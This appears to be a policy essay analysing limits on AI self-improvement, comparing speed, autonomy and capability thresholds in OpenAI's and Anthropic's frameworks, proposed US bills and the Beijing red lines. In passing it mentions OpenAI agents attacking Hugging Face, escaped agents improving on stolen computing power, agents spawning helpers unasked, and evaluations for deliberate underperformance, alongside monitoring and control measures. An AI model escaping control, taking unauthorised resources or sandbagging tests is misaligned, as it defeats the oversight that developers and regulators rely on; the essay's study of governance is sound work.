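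Such a leap would also fall outside both thresholds that Clymer and colleagues propose, because both depend on what AI agents can do. But governments and defenders would have no more time to respond than if agents had made the discovery. The leap is less worrying in one respect, because it may be a single event. Unless it also speeds up research, it doesn't bring the next leap closer.

### Could a limit on one replace a limit on the other?

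If AI agents do most of a company's research and account for most of its speed, a limit on autonomy and a limit on speed would restrict much of the same work. Elsewhere the results differ, and they also depend on whether the limit on autonomy requires people to understand the research or only to approve it.

| Case | Approval required | Understanding required | Speed limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do fast research that managers approve without understanding | Permitted | Prohibited | Prohibited |
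| Agents do fast research that a large staff understands | Permitted | Permitted | Prohibited |
| An escaped agent improves slowly | Prohibited | Prohibited | Permitted |
| Human researchers make a sudden leap | Permitted | Permitted | Prohibited |

A rule that people must understand their AI agents' work comes closer to covering both dangers than a rule that they must approve it. Managers can approve work without following it, but a rule requiring understanding would slow down any company that could not find enough skilled people to follow what its agents did. A company that did find them could still move as fast as those people could follow. Its staff might understand each new model even if hospitals, banks and governments had no time to prepare for it.

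A speed limit and a rule requiring human understanding would differ most if AI research became too difficult for people to understand at any pace. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. More time to think would not help the dog. The rule would stop the research at that point, while the speed limit would let it continue slowly even though nobody could judge it.

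A speed limit is also a poor substitute for human direction before that point, because it gives people time but doesn't make them use it. OpenAI's staff, for example, had weeks in which they could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A speed limit might even encourage automation, because a company that could not go faster could still save money by replacing researchers with agents. That would leave fewer people who understood the work.

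## Which danger do company thresholds and government proposals target?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each set a threshold based at least partly on the speed of AI research. But in September 2026, the only kind of self-improvement OpenAI said it should not yet pursue was the fully autonomous kind. Members of the US Congress have proposed two other approaches. One would require a government agency's permission for self-improvement, and the other would prohibit AI above a certain level of ability, however it is built.

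### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company handles capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as an AI system's ability "to accelerate AI research, including to increase the system's own capability".

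Each area has two levels of concern. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI must then have strong security around the model.

At OpenAI's Critical level, a model is capable of "recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI accepts as a sign of this either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a new generation of models developed in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", if the company can sustain that pace "for several months". Its example is the step from o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

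Human approval makes no difference to either test. An agent could be a superhuman scientist even if people chose all its projects. The speed test would be met if 20 weeks' work took only four. If people had spent two of those 20 weeks reviewing the new model, they could keep the full review and still finish in four weeks, as long as AI agents did the other 18 weeks' work nine times as fast. OpenAI would then have to stop, even though its staff had approved every model.

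OpenAI justifies the halt by arguing that faster research could produce new risks more quickly than its current oversight could identify and reduce them. This is the argument from adaptation lag, although OpenAI includes losing control of the AI itself among those risks.

In 2025 OpenAI split up the framework's "Model Autonomy" category and gave self-improvement its own thresholds, because it saw a separate danger in "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". It moved two other abilities, acting for long periods without human direction and surviving and replicating independently, to a list of subjects for further research that do not trigger a halt. So before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI considered rapid self-improvement a better-understood danger than an agent acting alone.

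Approval matters once the halt has begun. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards to require, top management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. No outside body has to agree before development resumes.

OpenAI can also change the framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework because its Astra model had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. The new rules may well be stricter, since OpenAI had also introduced monitoring that required about 20 per cent more computing power. But the company could also use a rewrite to relax a threshold that its models are approaching.

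The monitoring is a safeguard against autonomy, and it may do little to reduce speed. Even if research depended entirely on computing power, a 20 per cent computing overhead would slow a company working at five times today's pace only to about 4.2 times.

### Would OpenAI stop too late?

A 2026 forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI would stop only after a great deal of dangerous progress. If "several months" means six, a company working five times as fast would make 30 months' progress at the old pace before it had to halt, which the post rounds up to three years. Thirty months' progress is 37.5 points on Epoch AI's index at today's rate of about 15 points a year. The post also predicts that a company that reached five times the old pace would soon reach 10 or 20 times.

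The other test may not give an earlier warning, because an agent must already be better than human scientists to meet it. OpenAI also gives no benchmark for deciding when an agent has reached that level.

The post calls the speed test unmeasurable too, because OpenAI doesn't define a generation, say how to compare generations, or specify how many months it means. Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training algorithms improve has a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. The author therefore suspects a fivefold speedup might be within the margin of error.

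That seems too pessimistic, at least if OpenAI used a measure like Epoch AI's index. The table compares how far models would advance at different speeds, starting from 15 points a year.

| Pace | Gain in three months | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 3.75 points | 7.5 points |
| Twice today's | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| Five times today's | 18.75 points | 37.5 points |

If models improved at five times today's pace, they would gain 15 points more than usual in three months. That should be obvious, since the uncertainty interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.5 points wide. A doubling of the pace would add only 3.75 points, which is much easier to miss. A company therefore shouldn't need six months to detect a fivefold speedup, which makes the delay harder to justify.

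A stronger objection is that OpenAI itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold. According to the post, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 shows that outside organisations tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities, and whether it deliberately underperformed in tests. Self-improvement was the only one of the framework's three areas with no outside evaluator. It is also the area where a finding against the company could stop it from building its next model.

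The post also criticises a clause that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without similar protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and conclude that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. These conditions are worth having, but OpenAI would be judging the risk of its own decision. A halt lasts only until the safeguards are good enough, so a lower standard could end it sooner.

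As an alternative, the author wants development to halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, and wants an independent body to decide when that has happened. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading AI conference will accept. The author estimates that if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.5 months, the world has about two years to prepare.

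The proposal needs to specify whether "two months" means calendar time or working time. Two calendar months contain about 1,440 hours, which is just over two doublings of the roughly 330 hours in two months of full-time work. Using working time would therefore bring the halt about seven months closer.

This would also replace a limit on speed with a limit on capability, since a model that reached a two-month horizon would trigger the halt whether it had taken one year or five. The advantage is that research would stop before months of very rapid progress. But as Ord warns, a model with a long horizon may still lack original ideas, so the halt might come too early. The author admits that two months is somewhat arbitrary, but thinks it matters more to commit to a definite number in advance.

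### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The same post says that Anthropic used a twofold speedup as its threshold. If a company stopped only after sustaining that speedup for six months, it would make a year's progress in the meantime, compared with two and a half years under a fivefold threshold. But a twofold speedup is harder to detect.

A dispute in November 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell whether AI progress has crossed a speed threshold. METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. That range is too wide to show whether progress had crossed a twofold threshold, though a fivefold threshold lies outside it.

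Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That was her own reading of METR's report and the policy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as promising the company's own analysis, including its position relative to the policy's threshold.

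Outsiders can't easily settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the risks. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

His second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence for a speed limit could help companies exceed it. But it justifies keeping the details from rivals, not from a government inspector bound to secrecy. A company that gives this reason should be more willing to let an independent body decide whether it has crossed the threshold.

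The result also depends on the baseline, because the industry's pace nearly doubled in 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. A company now advancing by 30 points a year would be moving at twice the later rate but 3.75 times the earlier one. OpenAI's threshold has the same problem, because it compares progress with 2024, the year the pace changed. Five times the earlier rate would be 40 points a year, and five times the later rate would be 75.

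METR's findings also show that a company could cross a speed threshold without crossing an autonomy threshold. McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, so people were still essential at Anthropic when its progress had roughly doubled in speed. A rule against a twofold speedup might have applied to the company at that point, even though a rule against fully autonomous research would not have.

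The Straits Times reported that Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei describes this as a speed limit, and it applies even when managers want to approve the research. But older models can continue the work during those two weeks, so the delay may set the company back by less than 14 days.

Amodei also wants legislation to include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which he lists separately from pacing the frontier of AI as a whole. He therefore treats a loop in which each model quickly improves the next as a danger in its own right, though his proposal would also restrain progress from other sources.

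### OpenAI's changing definition

OpenAI's public definition of recursive self-improvement became narrower during 2026. In June, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in existing systems, which it explained as AI development "itself accelerated by AI". That definition concerns speed and covers research that people direct.

Three months later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer emphasized autonomy. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes fully autonomous recursive self-improvement as a process in which "AI systems independently drive successive generations of increasingly capable AI". He says that this isn't happening today and that OpenAI should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely".

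Lehane also reports that OpenAI's agents can do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. In June this might have counted as an early sign of recursive self-improvement, but he now says that it "is not recursive self-improvement", only evidence of where AI is heading. The line he draws does not rule out OpenAI's main research plan, since the company's stated aim is to build "automated AI researchers that work under human supervision".

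OpenAI does consider speed. Lehane wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, and says that companies should slow down if they can't otherwise meet certain safety standards. He also supports mandatory federal regulation. But he doesn't say what pace would be too fast, though he specifies the kind of autonomy that OpenAI should avoid.

OpenAI repeated the line later that month in a proposal for international standards. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company would make any decision to go ahead depend on whether people could stay in control and on "informed democratic choices". Requiring a democratic choice asks for more than an approval qualifier, which a manager's signature could satisfy.

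OpenAI's reasons for the standards cover both dangers. It said that AI might advance faster than people could understand or supervise it, and that people might lose practical control as AI took over more of the research. But the kind of self-improvement that OpenAI says it should not pursue reflects only the second concern.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's proposed international standards, countries would share ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and agree on how to classify and report incidents. A problem with human oversight could trigger an immediate review. OpenAI wants to develop the standards through the existing network of national AI safety institutes.

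The standards would be technical, and each government would decide whether to write them into law. OpenAI says it does not intend them as a system for licensing companies, reviewing models before release or approving models. A government could measure a company's progress and review its oversight under these standards, but it would need other laws to refuse permission.

OpenAI took the same position on American regulation in June. It wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable ones. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company said CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments". Under that arrangement, whoever approved self-improvement would still work for the company doing it.

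Separating testing from permission is defensible. A testing body that can't block a product may find it easier to get companies' cooperation, and technical experts may have no special authority to weigh medical benefits against catastrophic risks. But for that decision to be democratic, someone outside the company has to make it, and the standards alone would not provide for this.

### Khanna's bill and the question of who approves

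Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants to give that power to a new federal agency. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported on 29 September that Khanna planned to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act. Khanna had by then shared a summary with the broadcaster CNBC, so the details may differ in the bill.

The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". Both bans would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency had approved the activity.

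The summary, as reported, leaves unclear whether "on their own" also applies to self-improvement. If it does, a company could argue that its supervised agents fall outside the ban because people direct them. Otherwise, the ban would cover research that a company's managers had approved, and the company would have to wait for the agency. The bill could remove the doubt by defining recursive self-improvement to include supervised research.

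Like the Beijing statement, the bill would permit self-improvement after someone had approved it, but the bill would require that approval to come from an agency. A chief executive who approves research may gain a great deal from it, while an agency would have less to gain and could compare several companies. The bill would also place independent auditors inside every leading AI company, and they would report directly to the agency.

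An agency can also come under pressure. In Conitzer's game, the two players can be countries, and a government that fears a rival's lead may approve a step it would rather nobody took. Khanna tries to deal with this by asking the administration to seek enforceable international agreements and use targeted export controls.

According to the reported summary, the bill would let the agency limit the speed of self-improvement but would not require it to. If the agency gave a company a single approval for self-improvement, the company could then go as fast as it liked. But the agency would also license the training of models, so it could require a new licence for each generation and refuse to issue the next until safety work had caught up.

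Several other provisions address loss of control more directly. The agency would set standards for shutdown switches and isolated test environments. Employees who disabled safeguards, activity logs or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. These rules would help against a reckless employee or an escaping agent, but they would not slow a company that followed them.

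### Limits on capability

In a November 2026 statement, OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. Under its proposal, companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

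The limits in this proposal would apply whether people or agents had done the research, and however long it had taken. They could rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gives probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*N*</sub> to the *N* pieces that actually come next, its perplexity is

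(*p*<sub>1</sub> · *p*<sub>2</sub> · … · *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5, so a lower score is better.

Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, as long as everyone uses the same text and divides it into tokens in the same way. It is less useful as a measure of danger, because an agent that gets better tools or practises long tasks may become much better at research without becoming much better at predicting text. OpenAI accepts that regulators would need other evaluations too.

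At the lowest threshold, OpenAI wants companies to show mainly that people can still monitor their models, because this has become harder as models have grown more capable. A company would have to stop when its models reached a certain capability, and could continue once it showed that people could oversee them. This is sensible if companies can demonstrate good monitoring, but OpenAI doesn't propose a minimum time between thresholds, so a company that passed each test quickly could still advance too fast for everyone else to keep up.

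Senator Bernie Sanders and Democratic congressman Greg Casar propose a much stricter limit. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. It defines this partly as AI that can equal or outdo people at thinking "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also includes AI that people could easily modify to reach that level, and AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

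This is a low bar for something called superintelligence, because a system would only have to match people. The summary doesn't specify whether that means average people or experts, or how many tasks make a broad range. Some existing models might already qualify under a loose reading. If the definition is read strictly, a company could build a superhuman AI researcher that was poor at most other things and stay within the law, at least until that system built something more general.

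A separate part of the bill would cover such a researcher sooner. Sanders and Casar would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. During the pause, self-improvement at the frontier would presumably have to stop, regardless of how fast it was or who had approved it. Afterwards, the agency could permit advanced AI that met its rules, but not superintelligence.

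The penalties fit a prohibition rather than a licence. A company that broke the law could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. Unlike a rule with an approval qualifier, the prohibition fits the usual meaning of a red line, because permission from a manager or an official would not be a defence.

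Regulators enforcing a capability limit still have to account for speed. If the agency tested the best models every three months, it would have to intervene about 4 points below the limit on Epoch AI's index to stop a company from crossing it at today's pace of progress. At five times that pace, it would have to intervene about 19 points below the limit. Sanders and Casar want the agency to monitor models throughout development, which would shorten the gap between tests. Inspectors would still need time to interpret the results and order a halt, and a faster company would get further in that time.

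### The texts compared

The texts differ most in how they treat research that a company has approved.

| Text | What triggers it | What happens to approved work | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical threshold, 2025 | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | It must stop until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Speed and research capability |
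| Anthropic's acceleration threshold, as described in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* | Progress at twice an earlier rate | It counts towards the speedup | Speed |
| Anthropic's waiting period, reported by The Straits Times | The arrival of a new frontier model | It must do without the new model for 14 days | Speed |
| OpenAI's position in September 2026, set out by Lehane | AI independently driving successive generations | It may continue under human supervision, subject to safety standards | Autonomy |
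| Khanna's planned bill, reported by Stan | Recursive self-improvement, or a model changing its own objectives or controls | It needs federal safeguards and an agency's approval | Autonomy, and possibly speed |
| OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 | Reaching successive capability thresholds | It may continue once the company has demonstrated safeguards | Capability |
| The bill from Sanders and Casar | Matching people across a broad range of tasks, or being able to disempower humanity | It is illegal above that level; other advanced development must wait for a regulator | Capability |

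## Would a company building an automated researcher break the ban?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they are automating their own research, in enough detail to test a ban against their work. One such ban is the Beijing statement's first red line, under which no AI system may "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Both companies comply if this line restricts only what AI systems do, but if it restricts what they are capable of, OpenAI may break it by reaching its main research goal.

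### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would work "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Sam Altman set the deadlines for both systems in October 2025. The announcement includes no test for deciding when a system counts as an automated researcher.

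By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. eWeek cautions that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment still adds a workday to the total.

The agents also needed human help at least once in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning makes up only a tiny share of what the agents write. OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities" and decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It calls its measurements preliminary and admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

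### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published its own measurement on 17 September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measurement uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. An AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

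In August, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

The method could misstate Claude's share of the work. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were, so Anthropic's model was grading its own contribution. Written records might also miss what people worked out in conversation, which would make Claude's share look too large.

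Anthropic wants these figures to show how close the industry is to recursive self-improvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company uses this term to mean a model that builds its successor fully autonomously, which would put Anthropic some way off. But five days earlier, Amodei had used the same term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen at Anthropic. So a ban on "recursive self-improvement" that didn't define the term might cover Anthropic's current research or none of it.

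### If the rule covers only conduct

Suppose the Beijing sentence means that no AI system may improve itself unless people have approved and helped. OpenAI could then reach its goal for 2028 and still comply, because its plans include human supervision and its people choose the priorities and decide whether to scale up each system. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's definition of AL4 as work in which a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Claude's share of the research could therefore rise from 26 per cent to 100 per cent at that level without breaking the rule.

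The word "explicit" means that somebody must state their approval, but the signatories didn't specify what that person must approve. It could be a year's research plan, a training run, a result or a single action by an agent. People can't approve every action at the present scale. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Software checked each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in all.

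A second monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 of them to people. IT之家 reports that one or two in every thousand are flagged. If that figure refers to transcripts, people see only one in every one to two million through this system, although they also see the results of the agents they run themselves. Human approval can therefore apply only to larger units, such as projects and finished results.

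Bodkin and colleagues call approval "meaningless" if the approver doesn't understand the work. They argue that companies can't honestly follow the Beijing statement unless their staff understand what AI has written. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee who realises on some days, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

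They are probably right about what would make approval useful, but the Beijing text doesn't require it. Approval can be explicit without being informed, so a manager who approved every result without checking it would still satisfy the sentence as written.

A company may be more likely to break the rule on copying than the one on improvement. OpenAI's agents start other agents to help them, and Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described a stage of automation in which Claude starts most of the agents itself. If a second agent running the same model counts as an "exact copy", an agent that starts helpers without asking breaks the rule. The signatories were presumably thinking of systems that spread to other machines, and a company could reply that it approved the helpers when it switched the feature on. But without a definition of copying, the rule might forbid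 this routine feature while permitting an automated researcher.

### If the rule covers capability

The Beijing statement gives some reason to take "able to" literally. The IDAIS signatories wrote in the second red line that no AI system should "take actions" to increase its power unduly, but in the lines on self-improvement, cyberattacks and deception they wrote about what no system should "be able to" do. The difference might be an accident of drafting by a large group, but it fits a rule about capability better than one about conduct. The signatories also wanted developers to demonstrate convincingly, with rigorous tests or even mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines.

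Today's systems probably wouldn't break the ban. Suppose an agent has an even chance of completing a four-to-eight-hour task without help, which is a high estimate given OpenAI's figures. Its chance of completing ten such tasks in a row is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a thousand, and building a new model takes far more than ten. The real odds are somewhat better, because people sometimes step in when they don't need to and an agent can retry a failed step. Still, no agent seems close to building a better model alone.

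OpenAI could break the ban as soon as it built an automated researcher, even if people had approved every step. A system that can take an idea all the way to a tested result has most of the abilities it would need to build a successor, and supervision doesn't remove them. The company would comply only if the system still lacked something essential, such as the judgement to choose worthwhile experiments.

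OpenAI might answer that a system without access to chips can't train anything. Compliance would then depend on security, so the company would have to show that its agents could not obtain computing power without permission. That would be hard after the Hugging Face incident. The argument would also fail if someone stole the system.

A company might also argue that "No AI system" applies only to individual agents. Each of OpenAI's agents does a limited piece of the work, so perhaps none could build a successor alone, even if thousands could do it together. Unless the rule treats agents that work together as one system, a company could comply by dividing the job among them.

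The most direct test would be to give a system computing power and a goal, offer no help, and see whether it built something as capable as itself. The Beijing sentence might allow this if people approved it, but a system that passed would already have created the successor the test was meant to warn about. Safer tests measure only part of the ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic treats this skill as a prerequisite for original research, so low scores were once reassuring, but passing the test doesn't show that a model can do research of its own.

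Some researchers doubt that any test will work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many were sceptical about drawing a red line for it, and one warned that the more concrete the line, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger of an intelligence explosion. A regulator could reduce this problem by using several tests and replacing them as models improved, but it would have to justify each change to companies that had planned around the old tests.

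### What "and assistance" adds

The effect of adding the word "assistance" to "approval" depends on how much people must do. The table is based on the assumption that the rule covers only conduct and that a manager has approved the work.

| What counts as assistance | Work that Claude leads now | Fully automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying computing power and a goal | Permitted | Permitted |
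| Correcting the work as it proceeds | Permitted | Prohibited |
| Contributing ideas, designs or analysis | Doubtful | Prohibited |

If supplying computing power and a goal counted as assistance, the word "assistance" would add almost nothing to the rule, because any company that runs its own systems supplies both. A customer who pays a builder and asks for three bedrooms has approved the house but hasn't helped to build it. Lawyers usually presume that each word in a rule has some effect, which favours a stricter meaning, but the signatories were mostly scientists and weren't drafting a statute.

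Oversight isn't quite assistance either. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. People could do that without doing any of the research, just as a building inspector doesn't lay bricks. To assist, they would have to do some of the tasks that Chan and colleagues list as parts of research, such as coming up with ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results.

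Under this stricter meaning, the ban would apply to fully automated AI research and come close to the limits that company leaders already accept in public. OpenAI's position, for example, is that it should not yet pursue fully autonomous self-improvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei also distinguishes AI that helps with development from AI that builds its successor without human participation.

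But a company could easily meet even this standard. A researcher choosing between two experiments that the agents had designed would be a human contribution to the research. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes recursive self-improvement as an AI improving itself "with little to no help from humans". By that definition, a rule that accepted a little human help would permit some of the recursive self-improvement it was supposed to prevent.

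A government could instead require people to do a minimum share of the work. If that share were 5 per cent and people worked at their present pace, research could go at most 20 times as fast as now, however fast the agents were, unless the company hired more people. Regulators would then need to agree on what counts as 5 per cent of a research project. Anthropic's index shows that a company can at least estimate such shares, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on estimates made by the company's own model.

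### The case for the approval requirement

Even if the Beijing sentence covers only conduct, it forbids some dangerous things. An agent that starts a training run nobody ordered would break it, and so would an escaped system that improves itself on stolen computing power. Developers would have to show that their controls prevented both. OpenAI's experience in July suggests that this would take serious work.

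Explicit approval also identifies someone to hold responsible. If a new model does harm, investigators can ask who authorised it and what evidence that person had. This accountability may also improve the decision itself. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more carefully and were less likely to trust automation blindly. The effect would probably be weaker if a committee gave its approval once a year.

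The requirement also spares ordinary tools. A ban on all substantial AI help would disrupt more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research, and it might hit safety work especially hard. In one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, but about 12 per cent of the portion used for AI-driven research. These figures suggest that safety research there relies on AI more than other research does, though one week is a small sample and, as Raj notes, Anthropic considers computing power an imperfect measure of its attention to safety.

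Rival states might accept the requirement because they would give up so little. The Beijing signatories presented their red lines as a way for countries to coordinate, and no government wants AI that improves itself against that government's wishes. States would be more tempted to cheat on wider limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Earlier that year, Anthropic had itself weakened a promise to pause, so that it would do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

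A state that secretly let its AI improve without approval would risk losing control of its own systems, which reduces what it could gain by cheating. It would gain more if approval were slow and rivals had to wait for it. The agreement would therefore be most stable when approval was quick, but quick approval also offers the least protection.

### What the requirement leaves untouched

Both companies could follow a rule about conduct and still become much faster. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers by the second quarter of 2026. He started from the eightfold rise in the code staff merged and assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old. The estimate is his own opinion, some of his colleagues disagree, and only Claude had checked his mathematics. If he is right, Anthropic had probably crossed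 the threshold that Clymer and colleagues set for automating most research while people were still directing the work.

Anthropic thinks the trend could go much further. According to The Decoder, the company sketched three futures in June. In one, people still control the direction of research, but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic sees itself on this path and warns that it could lead to authoritarian surveillance and tailored manipulation campaigns. A rule that required only human approval would not prevent this future.

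In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A government that waited for AL5 would make the same mistake.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't seem to think that supervision is enough. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he published an essay on the dangers of accelerating progress on the same weekend as the announcement about the research intern. In it, he called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. If the Beijing sentence were law and covered only conduct, OpenAI might have to keep better records of who approved each step, but it could keep its March 2028 target.

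## How could a prohibition limit speed as well as autonomy?

To slow a company whose managers approve everything, a rule would have to limit something inspectors can measure. They could measure how much a developer's models improve, how much of the research AI does, how often a new model appears, how much computing power the developer uses, or how well its staff understand the work. A rule could be based on any of these, but a determined developer could comply with it and still leave much of the danger in place.

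### Why researchers distrust exact limits

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviewers had an optional question about a treaty that would bar AIs from copying or improving themselves autonomously, and they sometimes mentioned the Beijing statement.

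The researchers mostly agreed about the danger. Field and colleagues count 20 who saw automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, while Bodkin and colleagues cite 14 from the same study. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it.

The study's participants were divided on red lines, although almost all favoured more transparency. The study used a softer definition than the Beijing signatories did, since crossing a red line only had to trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. Even supporters of red lines saw problems. A forecasting researcher at a non-profit warned that a line becomes more "decoupled" from the danger as it becomes more concrete.

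A ban on starting an intelligence explosion covers the event people fear, but an inspector would have nothing to check. A ban on models that score above 90 per cent on a certain research test is easy to check, but a model could score 95 per cent and be harmless, or 85 per cent and be dangerous.

One researcher said that a red line set too early could hold back useful work, and one set too late would be useless when people needed it. Another expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former employee of a leading company was more favorable, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

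The study is a better guide to the arguments than to how many researchers hold them. The sample wasn't random, ten participants were recruited through recommendations and professional contacts, and Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the transcripts by opinion. The interviews also took place before the Hugging Face incident, which may have changed some researchers' minds.

In their World Economic Forum article, Russell and his co-authors say a prohibition should be clear, obviously right, and applied in the same way across contexts, countries and times. Complying with it should also take serious engineering, well beyond a simple filter on a model's output. They admit that some of their own examples don't fully meet these criteria. Advice on weapons of mass destruction, for instance, is hard to define because its value depends on what the user already knows.

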